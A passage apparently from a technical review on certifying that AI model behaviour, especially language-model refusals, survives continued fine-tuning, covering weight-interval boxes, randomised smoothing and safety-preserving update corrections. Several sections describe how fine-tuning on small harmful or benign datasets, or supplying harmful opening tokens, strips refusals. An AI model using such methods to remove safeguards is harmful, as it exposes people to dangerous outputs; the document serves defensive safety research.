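The main experiments rounded the networks' weights to fewer digits, a common way to make networks faster. IVAN's average speed-up over starting again was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on aircraft collision networks, and one hard case went from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random in five image classifiers. IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times faster than starting again when the changes were 2%, but slower on four of the five classifiers when they were 10%.

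An earlier tool, FANC, transfers bounds between networks, but works only for certain properties and with incomplete verifiers. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conclusions from an old proof, such as a combination of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. This reuse is sound under conditions that cover only new questions about the same network. After a weight update, a combination that was ruled out might become possible again.

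Ugare and colleagues do prove one case in which the old proof still holds after an update, without a new check. If only the last layer changes, they calculate how far its weights can move before the old proof could fail. Suppose the proof shows that the output is at least 2 when it needs to be at least 0, and the signals entering the last layer have a combined size of at most 10. The weights for that output can then move a total distance of 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. The property holds after any number of updates that keep the weights within that distance of their original values, so those values are the center of a small certified weight region.

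Outside such a region, faster checking is of limited help. If one proof takes ten minutes, checking 10,000 training steps takes 69 days, or 29 days if checking becomes 2.4 times faster. Checking only the versions that a developer plans to release would take far less time, but each proof would cover only the version checked.

### Conditions for covering continued learning

The successful cases share some features, though not every case needed all of them.

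| Condition | Where researchers met it | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate limits the update | Adaptive control derives the update from V; Chow and colleagues restrict it; Berkenkamp and colleagues check the result | The usual update follows the loss on the new data, but a developer could add a restriction or a check |
| The unknown has a known form | An unknown constant that enters linearly, or an error band that contains the truth | The developer knows the training rule, but may not know the future data, and behaviour depends on the weights in a highly non-linear way |
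| The program can evaluate the safety condition | Measured errors, or expected costs calculated from a full map | A judge model scores answers to a sample of prompts |
| Learning starts from a safe policy | Both reinforcement learning methods assume this for their proofs; adaptive control doesn't need it | Tests support the starting model's safety, usually without a proof |
| The calculations are small enough | A few state variables, or 625 grid cells | Billions of weights |

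Another advantage of adaptive control is that the controller learns from the same error the certificate is meant to control, so it receives a corrective signal whenever the system misbehaves. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks such a signal unless the developer adds safety examples to the training data.

A language model is easier to handle than a satellite in one respect, because a developer can save the weights before each update and restore them exactly. A safe fallback therefore requires little more than storage. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly return to the old policy when a new one has a smaller safe region. They can do this because their check detects when the region has shrunk. A developer would need a comparable check on refusals to know when to restore the earlier weights.

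## Why does fine-tuning change safety behaviour that nobody meant to change?

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even when the new training data has nothing to do with them. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Newer measurements confirm the effect, but its size varies a great deal.

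Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two small models on several datasets. They trained either all the weights or, using a method called LoRA that needs less compute, a small set of added weights while the original ones stayed frozen. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

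| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 maths problems raised its score most of the way to the level it reached after training on openly harmful data. Llama's score barely changed when all its weights were trained on the maths problems, and didn't rise at all with LoRA.

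Other researchers have seen little or no loss of safety from harmless data. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles raised its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark only from 7% to 8%. The rate was 93% when 5% of the training examples were harmful. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they added 5% unsafe examples to the training data in their experiments. Many tests of the defences described below use such mixtures, so they measure resistance to harmful data more than resistance to accidental loss of safety.

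### Safety scores and broken models

Some apparent losses of safety are losses of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with LoRA and tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell. In the most accurate versions of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on maths problems raised the share of harmful answers from 5.1% to 6.9%, while fine-tuning on science questions lowered it to 3.6%.

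The most alarming result came from training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, which raised Qwen-3-8B's harmful share from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers read the outputs of models trained on such data and found many that answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge model labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for a bomb recipe, for example, gives no help in making one.

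Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the new task, as a real developer would, and report safety alongside measures of capability. They recommend always including perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and tends to be high for gibberish. Even then, the measured change in safety can depend on the choice of prompts. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

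### Refusals that depend on the opening words

One explanation for why refusals are fragile is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with its base model, which had no safety training, and found that the two differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer.

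The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer had the opposite effect on safety-trained models, raising their rate of harmful completions from almost zero to more than 50%. Safety training rarely covers answers that begin harmfully, because people don't write examples that start to help and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

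Fine-tuning can undo a shallow change quickly. In the same work, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the opening tokens changed the most. Harmless data might have a similar but smaller effect. Worked maths solutions start straight away, so training on thousands of them could make "I cannot" a less likely opening. This experiment used harmful data, so it doesn't test that idea.

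Wang and colleagues tested 50 tokens that safety training had made more likely in Qwen2.5-7B, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Multiplying the odds of these tokens by about 150 at every position cut the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it only to 41.5%. So boosting these tokens is enough to produce refusals, but the model can often refuse without them. The test used only harmful prompts, and the boosted model might refuse harmless ones too.

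If this account is right, a certificate could cover only the probabilities of the opening tokens, which would be simpler than covering whole answers. Such a certificate wouldn't protect against an attacker who supplies the opening words.

### A basin in weight space

Another possible explanation is how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights. Peng and colleagues (2024) moved models' weights in random directions and found that safety held up within a certain distance of the original weights, an area they called a safety basin, and dropped sharply beyond it.

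Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AsFT* that the basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version to get an "alignment direction", and fine-tuned on harmful data to get a "harmful direction". For Llama-2-7B, the basin extended 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in the harmful direction. For Gemma-2-9B, it extended 67 times as far.

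These basins are not certified weight regions, because the researchers measured safety only at sampled points along a few lines through a space with billions of dimensions. Random directions alone would have been misleading, since the direction in which safety fails soonest was found only by training on harmful data. There may be worse directions that nobody has tried. The next section covers attempts to derive probabilistic bounds from these basins.

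### Correcting the update

If safety depends on certain directions in weight space, a developer could try to keep fine-tuning from moving the weights in dangerous directions. Several methods use the alignment direction as a guide. Suppose this direction is the horizontal axis, and fine-tuning moves two weights by (1, 2).

- **SafeLoRA** (2024) compares each finished update with its projection, here (1, 0). If the two are too dissimilar, it uses the projection instead. The cosine similarity is 0.45, below the default threshold of 0.5, so the update becomes (1, 0).
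- **AsFT** works during training. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the vertical part of the update, so the result is a compromise between the new task and the alignment direction.
- **CSULoRA** keeps the horizontal part of a finished update and shrinks the rest by a formula. The larger the rest is in comparison, the more it shrinks. In this example the update becomes about (1, 0.48).

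In a real model, these calculations apply to each layer's weight matrix. CSULoRA splits the update into four parts, according to whether its inputs and outputs match the directions that safety training changed most. It then shrinks every part except the one whose inputs and outputs both match.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first runs harmful requests paired with safe refusals through the model and records the signals entering each layer. It uses the main patterns in those signals as new coordinates for the weights, and calculates how strongly each coordinate affects the loss on the refusals. Fine-tuning then freezes the most important 10% of the coordinates and changes the rest.

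These methods can work well. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on data with 5% unsafe examples, it failed to refuse 60.6% of harmful requests, and CSULoRA reduced this to 1.7%. They detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so they didn't measure how harmful the other answers were. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on maths and attacked it in four ways. Their method reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 20.8% to 6.9%, but lowered maths accuracy by about two percentage points. Freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%, so the new coordinates account for the smaller part of the improvement.

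None of the methods comes with a proof that refusals survive. CSULoRA's theorem proves only that the corrected update is the best solution to a problem about distances between matrices. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the method "not as a formal guarantee of safe behavior". The difference between a base model and its safety-trained version also includes everything else the model learned in between, such as how to follow instructions. Freezing weights doesn't guarantee that refusals survive either, because refusals also depend on the weights that still change.

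The results vary between models, as expected of heuristics. Wang and colleagues trained several models on maths with 10% harmful examples. With SafeLoRA, the rate of harmful answers was 9% on Llama-3.1-8B but 57% on Gemma-2-9B. With AsFT, it was 7% on Llama-3.2-1B but 95% on Llama-3.1-8B, worse than the 87% from ordinary fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, in one case with harmless science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen-3-8B both less accurate and less safe.

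### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why avoiding dangerous directions at the start may not be enough. They measure a behaviour by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and define the safety loss as the drop in this number. They assume that the model is already ideal before fine-tuning, though an appendix weakens this assumption. For a small change u in the weights, the safety loss is then approximately

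½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answers respond to a small move in each direction.

Fine-tuning can change safety behaviour even if only a few directions in weight space affect it, because its updates aren't random and their direction changes during training. A random update should be almost harmless in that case. With 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion weights, only about a millionth of the update's squared length would fall in them.

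The Alignment Instability Condition describes when this change of direction causes trouble. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** F is large in a few directions and close to zero in all others.
- **Initial orthogonality.** Pg is close to zero, so training starts by moving almost entirely in harmless directions.
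- **Curvature coupling.** The size of F^½PHg is at least some γ above zero, so the path bends into the sensitive directions.

Let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If the steps are tiny, the weights have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + a remainder of order t³

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does, so the weights drift in those directions in proportion to t². Since the safety loss depends on the square of that drift, Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴.

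A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change safety unintentionally. Weight a affects the new task and weight s affects safety. Both start at zero, the safety loss is ½s², and the fine-tuning loss is −a − a·s. At the start, only a has a non-zero gradient. But once a has grown, increasing s also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training increases s too. After a short time t, a is about t, s is about t²/2 and the safety loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling t multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

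Loss that grows with t⁴ rises slowly at first. If the initial gradient pointed into sensitive directions, the loss would grow with t², which is much faster at small t. Growth with t⁴ could explain why a model seems stable for a while and then fails quickly.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments don't measure γ or test whether the loss follows a fourth power, but they do address the other parts of the theory. To check low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers. A few directions dominated the estimate. But if each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could have at most 100 non-zero directions for any model, so part of this pattern comes from the method.

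They also calculated an overlap score, uᵀFu, for the total change u that each dataset produced. When they trained all the weights, harmful data and bad financial or medical advice gave higher scores than harmless data. A set of 100 instructions that other researchers had selected because it damages safety did not have an unusually high score. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship. The score requires a finished update, so a developer can calculate it before testing the model but not before training it.

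### Where the argument holds

The result about drift is sound, but it covers only an initial period of unspecified length. If the initial gradient has even a small sensitive part, the lower bound is also uninformative at first, until the t² term outgrows that part's contribution. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness rise and then fall over five passes through the data, so the early growth is not a reliable guide to a whole training run.

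The step from drift to safety loss has a gap. The approximation ½uᵀFu has an error that can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, and the proof drops this error without justification. A change to the two-weight example shows that this matters. Let the safety loss be

½(s − √(1 + a²) + 1)²

At the start this has the same F as ½s², so all three parts of the condition still hold. But training follows the curve s = √(1 + a²) − 1 exactly, and the safety loss is zero everywhere on it, so the behaviour never changes even though the weights drift as predicted. An appendix limits how fast the sensitive directions may turn. That limit would exclude this example if calculated as in the appendix's proof, but the proof drops the same error. The fourth-power law needs a further assumption that keeps the error small compared with t⁴.

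The argument shows that the direction of the first update alone cannot guarantee safety. In the original example, the first gradient has no sensitive part, yet safety still declines. Springer and colleagues extend the criticism to methods that project updates away from sensitive directions, but it does not hold if the projection applies at every step. Removing the s part of each step keeps s at zero, so the original safety loss never rises.

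A fixed projection can also fail because the sensitive directions may turn. In the modified example, holding s at zero takes the weights off the safe curve and produces a loss of about t⁴/8, which ordinary training would have avoided. Springer and colleagues recommend tracking the sensitive directions as they change. A later section covers corrections recomputed at every step.

A certified weight region doesn't depend on the direction of the first update, and it can allow a small loss. Suppose the developer in the original example accepts a safety loss of up to 0.001. Every point with s between −0.044 and 0.044 meets that limit, however the weights got there. Ordinary training leaves this region at about t = 0.3, so the training rule would have to stop there or push the weights back. The fourth-power law affects how soon this must happen, but it doesn't make the region less safe.

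*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance within a radius r of the original weights, then training that stays within r can raise that loss by at most L × r, whatever path it takes. In the paper's experiments with Llama-2-7B, keeping the weights closer to the original preserved more of the earlier training but limited how much the model could learn of the new task. The earlier training data were general instructions rather than refusals.

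Chen and colleagues assume a suitable L exists but don't calculate it. To use their bound as a certificate, someone would have to prove that a specific value of L holds throughout the region, including in directions no experiment has tried.

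## Can a whole region of weights be certified before training continues?

To cover every direction at once, a developer can put a box around the model's weights. The box gives each weight an interval, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and a verifier proves that the behavioural property holds for every combination of weights in the box. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as a final step moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest endpoint. If training moves this weight to 1.3, the final step sets it to 1.1. The developer has the proof before training starts and doesn't need a new one for the updated model.

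An auditor can also easily check whether a released model is still in the box by comparing each weight with its lower and upper limits. But someone who downloads the weights can leave out the last step, and further training can then move them outside the box.

### InterContiNet

This approach comes from research on *continual learning*, in which a network learns several tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive in snow and must still be able to after a summer of further training. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, stores a centre and a radius for every weight. For each new task, it does the following:

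1. Train the centres in the ordinary way, but keep them inside the box from the previous task.
2. Set each radius to the largest value that keeps the new box inside the old one.
3. Shrink the radii until every setting of the weights in the new box is sure to classify enough of the training examples correctly.

Each box lies inside the previous one, so a guarantee about the first task holds throughout later training. One network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. If the developer requires it to keep 95% of that accuracy, its accuracy on the first task cannot fall below about 90.5%.

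A box only crudely approximates the set of all weights that do well on a task, and it leaves out many good settings. But the full set is highly irregular, and finding where several such sets overlap is NP-hard, so no known method can always do it quickly. Two boxes are easy to compare, one weight at a time.

The table shows average accuracy over five tasks after the network has learned all of them. Each task covers two of the ten classes in a dataset of handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). The fourth column gives the best result among the other methods tested, none of which stores old examples.

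| Test | Plain training | InterContiNet | Best other method | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pair known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Digits, odd or even | 64.6% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| Digits, all ten classes | 19.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |
| Photographs, pair known | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Photographs, all ten classes | 15.6% | 19.1% | 17.4% | 82.7% |

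InterContiNet performs about as well as many methods without guarantees, but all of them do badly when the network has to choose among all ten classes. Guaranteeing performance on old tasks doesn't help the network learn new ones.

Measured accuracy can also be far higher than the guaranteed minimum. When Wołczyk and colleagues required the network to keep only 5% of its accuracy on the first task, it still scored above 90% on that task. They acknowledge that the box may shrink to nothing over a long series of tasks, though in a test with 20 tasks the network could still learn at the end. InterContiNet excludes batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales signals using running averages, because nobody can predict those averages for future data.

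### Interval bounds over weights

To certify a box, the verifier has to bound the network's output for every setting of the weights inside it. Bound propagation can do this if the weights are intervals and the input is a fixed number.

Suppose the input is 2, each layer multiplies its input by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the property is that the output is at least 1.5.

| Layers | Lowest output | Highest output | Property |
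|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | Proved |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.42 | Proved |
| 3 | 1.458 | 2.662 | Not proved |

The failure with three layers is real, because the box contains the setting in which all three weights are 0.9, where the output is 1.458. Even a better verifier could not certify this box, so the developer needs a smaller box. Intervals from 0.91 to 1.09 would work, because the lowest output would be 1.507. With ten layers, every weight would have to stay above about 0.972 if all the intervals were the same.

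In other cases the property holds throughout the box but the bounds are too loose to prove it. As with ReLU(z) − z earlier, this happens when the same quantity appears in two terms. If the first layer's output h is between 1.8 and 2.2 and the next layer computes 3h − 2h, the result is always at least 1.8, but interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 5.4 − 4.4 = 1.0.

Bounding each example separately and then averaging the results loosens the accuracy bound further. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly when a certain weight is exactly 1, but gets the first image wrong if the weight is any lower and the second wrong if it is any higher. No setting gets both wrong, so accuracy is never below 50%. The usual calculation takes the worst weights for each image separately, which gives a lower bound of 0%.

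Loose bounds don't produce false certificates. They make the certified box smaller than it could be, which leaves the model less room to learn.

### Finding a large box

InterContiNet looks for a box that meets the requirement, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. As described earlier, they require that the average score for violating the property be at most δ for every setting of the weights in the region. In their experiments the score is one minus accuracy, so δ = 0.1 would require at least 90% accuracy. A region that contains another is at least as good for learning, since the trainer can still use every setting in the smaller one.

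Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so they make three simplifications. They consider only boxes, average the score over a finite sample instead of the distribution, and use interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound on that average. Their search tries to maximise

size of the box + λ × (δ − upper bound)

where λ works like a price for breaking the limit. The search alternates between moving the ends of the intervals to increase this expression and adjusting λ. If the bound is above δ, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls towards zero. This is known as a *primal-dual* method.

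In the three-layer example, every weight can range from 1 − r to 1 + r. At r = 0.05 the lowest output is 1.715, above the required 1.5, so the search increases r. At r = 0.1 the lowest output is 1.458, so λ rises, which reduces r. The two effects balance at about r = 0.091, where the lowest output is 1.5.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues guide the search with the probability the network gives to the correct class, because accuracy jumps whenever an answer changes and has zero gradient everywhere else. The search may stop at a box that slightly breaks the limit, so they finish by calculating a guaranteed minimum for the actual accuracy. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

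The largest box may not be the most useful. In the three-layer example, another valid box fixes the first two weights at 1 and lets the third be anything from 0.75 upwards. That box would be ideal for a next task that depended on the third weight, but useless for one that depended on the first. In one of the researchers' tests, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for the next task had appeared early. The researchers think the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that have little effect on the output. Their program therefore saves boxes during the search and certifies each one. Later training uses the saved box that is closest to the proposed weights or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

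### Several tasks and look-ahead data

After each task, the program finds a box for that task and keeps only the part that overlaps with the earlier boxes. If the first box allows a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second allows 1.05 to 1.3, the weight must then stay between 1.05 and 1.1. The overlap always contains the current weights, because training on the second task ended inside the first box and the search builds the second box around that point. But the overlap may become too small for the network to learn anything more.

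A developer who has kept some examples from the old tasks can avoid this by finding a new box around the current weights for all the tasks together. The allowed region can then move as the model learns, instead of only shrinking.

*Look-ahead data* are examples of the next task that the developer has in advance. The search can use them to identify the weights that task will need, then freeze most of the others and give these more room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on two digit tasks, averaging over 15 runs.

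| How the search chose the box | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 20% |
| Freeze the 5% of weights most important to the first task | 39% |
| Use look-ahead data and freeze 82.5% of weights | 73% |
| Use look-ahead data and freeze 95% of weights | 5% to 7% |

Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 18 percentage points even in the best case.

The guarantee about the first task holds for any later training data, but the box is less useful if the look-ahead data turn out to be unrepresentative. The method therefore works best when the developer has a good idea of what the later training data will look like. This may be realistic for planned updates, such as adding support for another language, but less so for online learning from whatever users do next.

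### How much of a model the experiments certify

The experiments put very different parts of a model inside the box.

| Experiment | Weights inside the box | Property to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST (digits) | A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | Accuracy on earlier pairs of digits |
| Split-CIFAR (photographs) | Only the final part of a ResNet18 | Accuracy on earlier pairs of classes |
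| Hate speech | One linear layer | Balanced accuracy on the first dataset |
| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer | Balanced accuracy on English text |

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot certified and measured accuracy for all four but don't give the values in a table. On Split-MNIST, every continual learning method kept its accuracy on old tasks when it knew which pair a digit came from. In the two harder versions, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. When the network had to choose among all the digits, the certified method was competitive with uncertified ones, and with 15,000 stored examples it did better than A-GEM, an established method that stores old examples but provides no guarantee. Its certified limits were also less likely to collapse than InterContiNet's.

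Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the certificates, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to the search for the box, but the search took only 13 of the 27 extra seconds. Most of the rest presumably went on moving weights back into the box during training.

For Split-CIFAR, they trained a whole ResNet18 on the first pair of classes and then froze nearly all of it. The main text describes the part that kept learning as the final linear layer, but an appendix describes it as a small classifier with more than one layer. Either way, freezing alone protected most of the network's behaviour from further training.

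The last two experiments are about "foundation model fine-tuning", but **the language models in them never change.** Each model turns a text into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers train only a single linear layer to classify the embeddings. In the hate speech experiment, they used embeddings from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba. For each model, they trained the layer on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, found a certified box, and then trained the layer further on one of five other datasets. The box sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new dataset, but in other cases the classifier matched or beat a reference classifier trained without a certificate. Certified accuracy on Jigsaw was often substantial, even for the worst weights in the box.

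The sentiment experiment started with a classifier for English text and trained it further on other languages. With several of the embedding models, the certified method performed about as well as EWC, an uncertified method, and occasionally better.

These certificates could help a company that regularly retrains a hate speech filter and doesn't want it to get worse at its original task. But they give very little evidence about whether a chatbot will keep refusing harmful requests, since ordinary fine-tuning changes the layers that produce the answers.

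A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds. Each class's score uses its own weights, so all the scores can take their worst values at once, and the bounds for any one example are exact. They become loose only when averaged over examples. In a deeper network, uncertainty in an early layer passes through every later one, and interval arithmetic loosens the bounds along the way. The search therefore tends to give the last layers wider intervals than the first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a sufficiently deep network may be "effectively 'frozen'".

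They suggest that the method can, in principle, handle arbitrarily large models. This is true in that a valid box always exists if the model has the property now, but the box could be so narrow that hardly any weight can move. Their bounds also assume that each activation function never falls as its input rises. ReLU satisfies this, but many language models use functions such as GELU, which dips below zero before rising. This can be fixed by calculating the function's lowest and highest values on an interval. The looseness of the bounds in deep networks is a much bigger obstacle.

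### From a sample to a distribution

Hoeffding's inequality extends the certified accuracy from the sample to the distribution, at the cost of a correction. With N independent examples and a probability β of being wrong, the developer has to subtract

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

from the certified accuracy. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 3.9 percentage points. A box with a certified accuracy of 90% on the sample therefore guarantees 86.1% on the distribution. With 200 examples the correction is 8.7 points, and with 10,000 it is 1.2.

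The correction can cover every setting of the weights in the box at once. For each example, the bounds give the worst result they allow anywhere in the box. The average of these worst results is an ordinary sample average, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and no setting of the weights in the box can have a worse average.

But this argument holds only if the box was chosen without looking at the sample. If the search used the same examples to shape the box, the box may work better on them than on other examples.

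The published method doesn't clearly meet this requirement. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the evaluation examples should be held out during training. But the algorithm in their appendix uses the same dataset to train the network and to search for the box, and they don't describe a separate set for the final certificate. If the experiments followed that algorithm, their certificates cover only the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't extend them to the distribution. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that InterContiNet's guarantees cover only its training set.

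The developer could easily fix this by setting aside 1,000 examples and using them only to calculate the certified accuracy once the box is final. This accuracy would probably be lower than on the examples used to determine the box, but the guarantee would be valid.

Saving several boxes requires a larger correction, because any of them may be selected during later training. The settings listed for Split-MNIST would save ten boxes, one every 20 iterations for 200 iterations. With 1,000 fresh examples, the correction that covers all ten at once is 5.1 points. The Split-CIFAR settings would produce 100 boxes and require a correction of 6.2 points.

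Balanced accuracy also needs a larger correction when one class is rare. It is the average of the accuracies on each class, so the few examples in the rare class can count for half the score. With 100 hateful comments and 900 harmless ones, the correction is about 6.5 points instead of 3.9.

### Random noise instead of a box

*Randomised smoothing* gives another kind of certified region by adding random noise to the weights, without using interval bounds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, adding the noise to the image rather than the weights. The technique treats the network as a black box, so it works for any architecture or size.

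To apply it to training, add an independent random number to every weight before each answer, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the resulting noisy model behaves correctly. If training then moves the weights by a total distance d, in any direction, the noisy model still behaves correctly with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

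where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The worst case is a model that behaves correctly on one side of a flat boundary in weight space and fails everywhere on the other side. If p = 0.99, that boundary is 2.33σ from the original weights. If training moves the weights straight towards it by σ, they are then 1.33σ from it. Noise then carries the model over the boundary 9.2% of the time, so the probability of correct behaviour is 0.908.

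| Distance moved | Guarantee if p = 0.99 | Guarantee if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.966 | 0.783 |
| σ | 0.908 | 0.611 |
| 2σ | 0.628 | 0.236 |
| 3σ | 0.250 | 0.043 |

This gives a value for L, which nobody had calculated for the L × r bound in the previous section. For the noisy model, L is at most about 0.4/σ for any network. The formula above is tighter than the L × r bound, which would guarantee only 0.59 with p = 0.99 and d = σ.

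Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply this to a full-sized language model in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added noise of σ = 0.003 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on harmful requests. A statistical test on 100,000 samples showed, with 99% confidence, that its average safety score under this noise was at least 0.9. The guarantee covers fine-tuning of all 7 billion weights, far more than interval bounds can handle, but only if the weights move a tiny distance.

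| Distance moved | Guaranteed safety score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.83 | |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 | |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | The radius that the paper lists as guaranteed |
| 0.071 | Almost 0 | Training on harmful requests with a very small step size |
| 3.14 | Almost 0 | Training on general instructions |
| 152 | Almost 0 | The official long-context version of the model |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the fine-tuned models they measured falls inside the guaranteed region. The radius they give, 0.01, is also generous, because at that distance the theorem guarantees a safety score of only about 0.02 if we know only that p is at least 0.9.

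More testing wouldn't extend the guarantee far. Even if the noisy model behaved safely in all 100,000 samples, the test would only show that p is at least 0.99995, and the guaranteed score would fall to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012. To guarantee 0.5 at a distance of 0.071, the noisy model's failure rate would have to be below 10⁻¹²⁰, which is too low to establish by sampling.

The radius is so small because the guarantee has to cover the worst direction, and noise spread over 7 billion weights is typically only about 0.003 along any one direction. The noise's total length is about 251, so the model can handle very large random changes. Researchers see the same difference when they find wide basins in random directions but a steep drop when they search for harmful ones.

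More noise would give a larger radius, as long as the model still worked. To get the 0.908 guarantee at a distance of 0.071, the noise level σ would have to be 0.071, about 24 times larger than in the test. When the researchers moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights in a random direction, its coding score fell from 0.88 to zero once the average change per weight reached about 0.006.

Developers could train models to tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding noise with σ = 0.01 at every step, then fine-tuned it without noise on instructions. Its loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while an ordinarily trained model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The noise reduced forgetting somewhat, but a σ of 0.01 would give a certified radius of only a few hundredths at best.

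Another option would be to add noise only to the weights that fine-tuning can change. If there were a million of these, and the model could tolerate noise with the same total length of 251, σ could be about 0.25, which would cover some light fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and a model might well tolerate much less noise when the noise is concentrated in fewer weights.

### The certificate is for the noisy model

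*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes smoothing as replacing the original classifier with a new one, and the certificate covers only the new one. The same is true when noise is added to the weights. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests at every setting of its weights except in a tiny region around θ′, where it always complies. Noise almost never moves the weights into that region, so the smoothed model passes certification. But if fine-tuning ends exactly at θ′ and the developer releases the model without noise, it will comply with every harmful request.

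To use the guarantee as stated, the developer would have to add fresh noise before each answer, drawing 7 billion random numbers each time for Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once, and report that this works about as well in practice. Their theorem for this case assumes a limit on how sharply the score can change with the weights. A score based on passes and failures has no such limit in general, because a tiny change in the weights can turn a pass into a failure.

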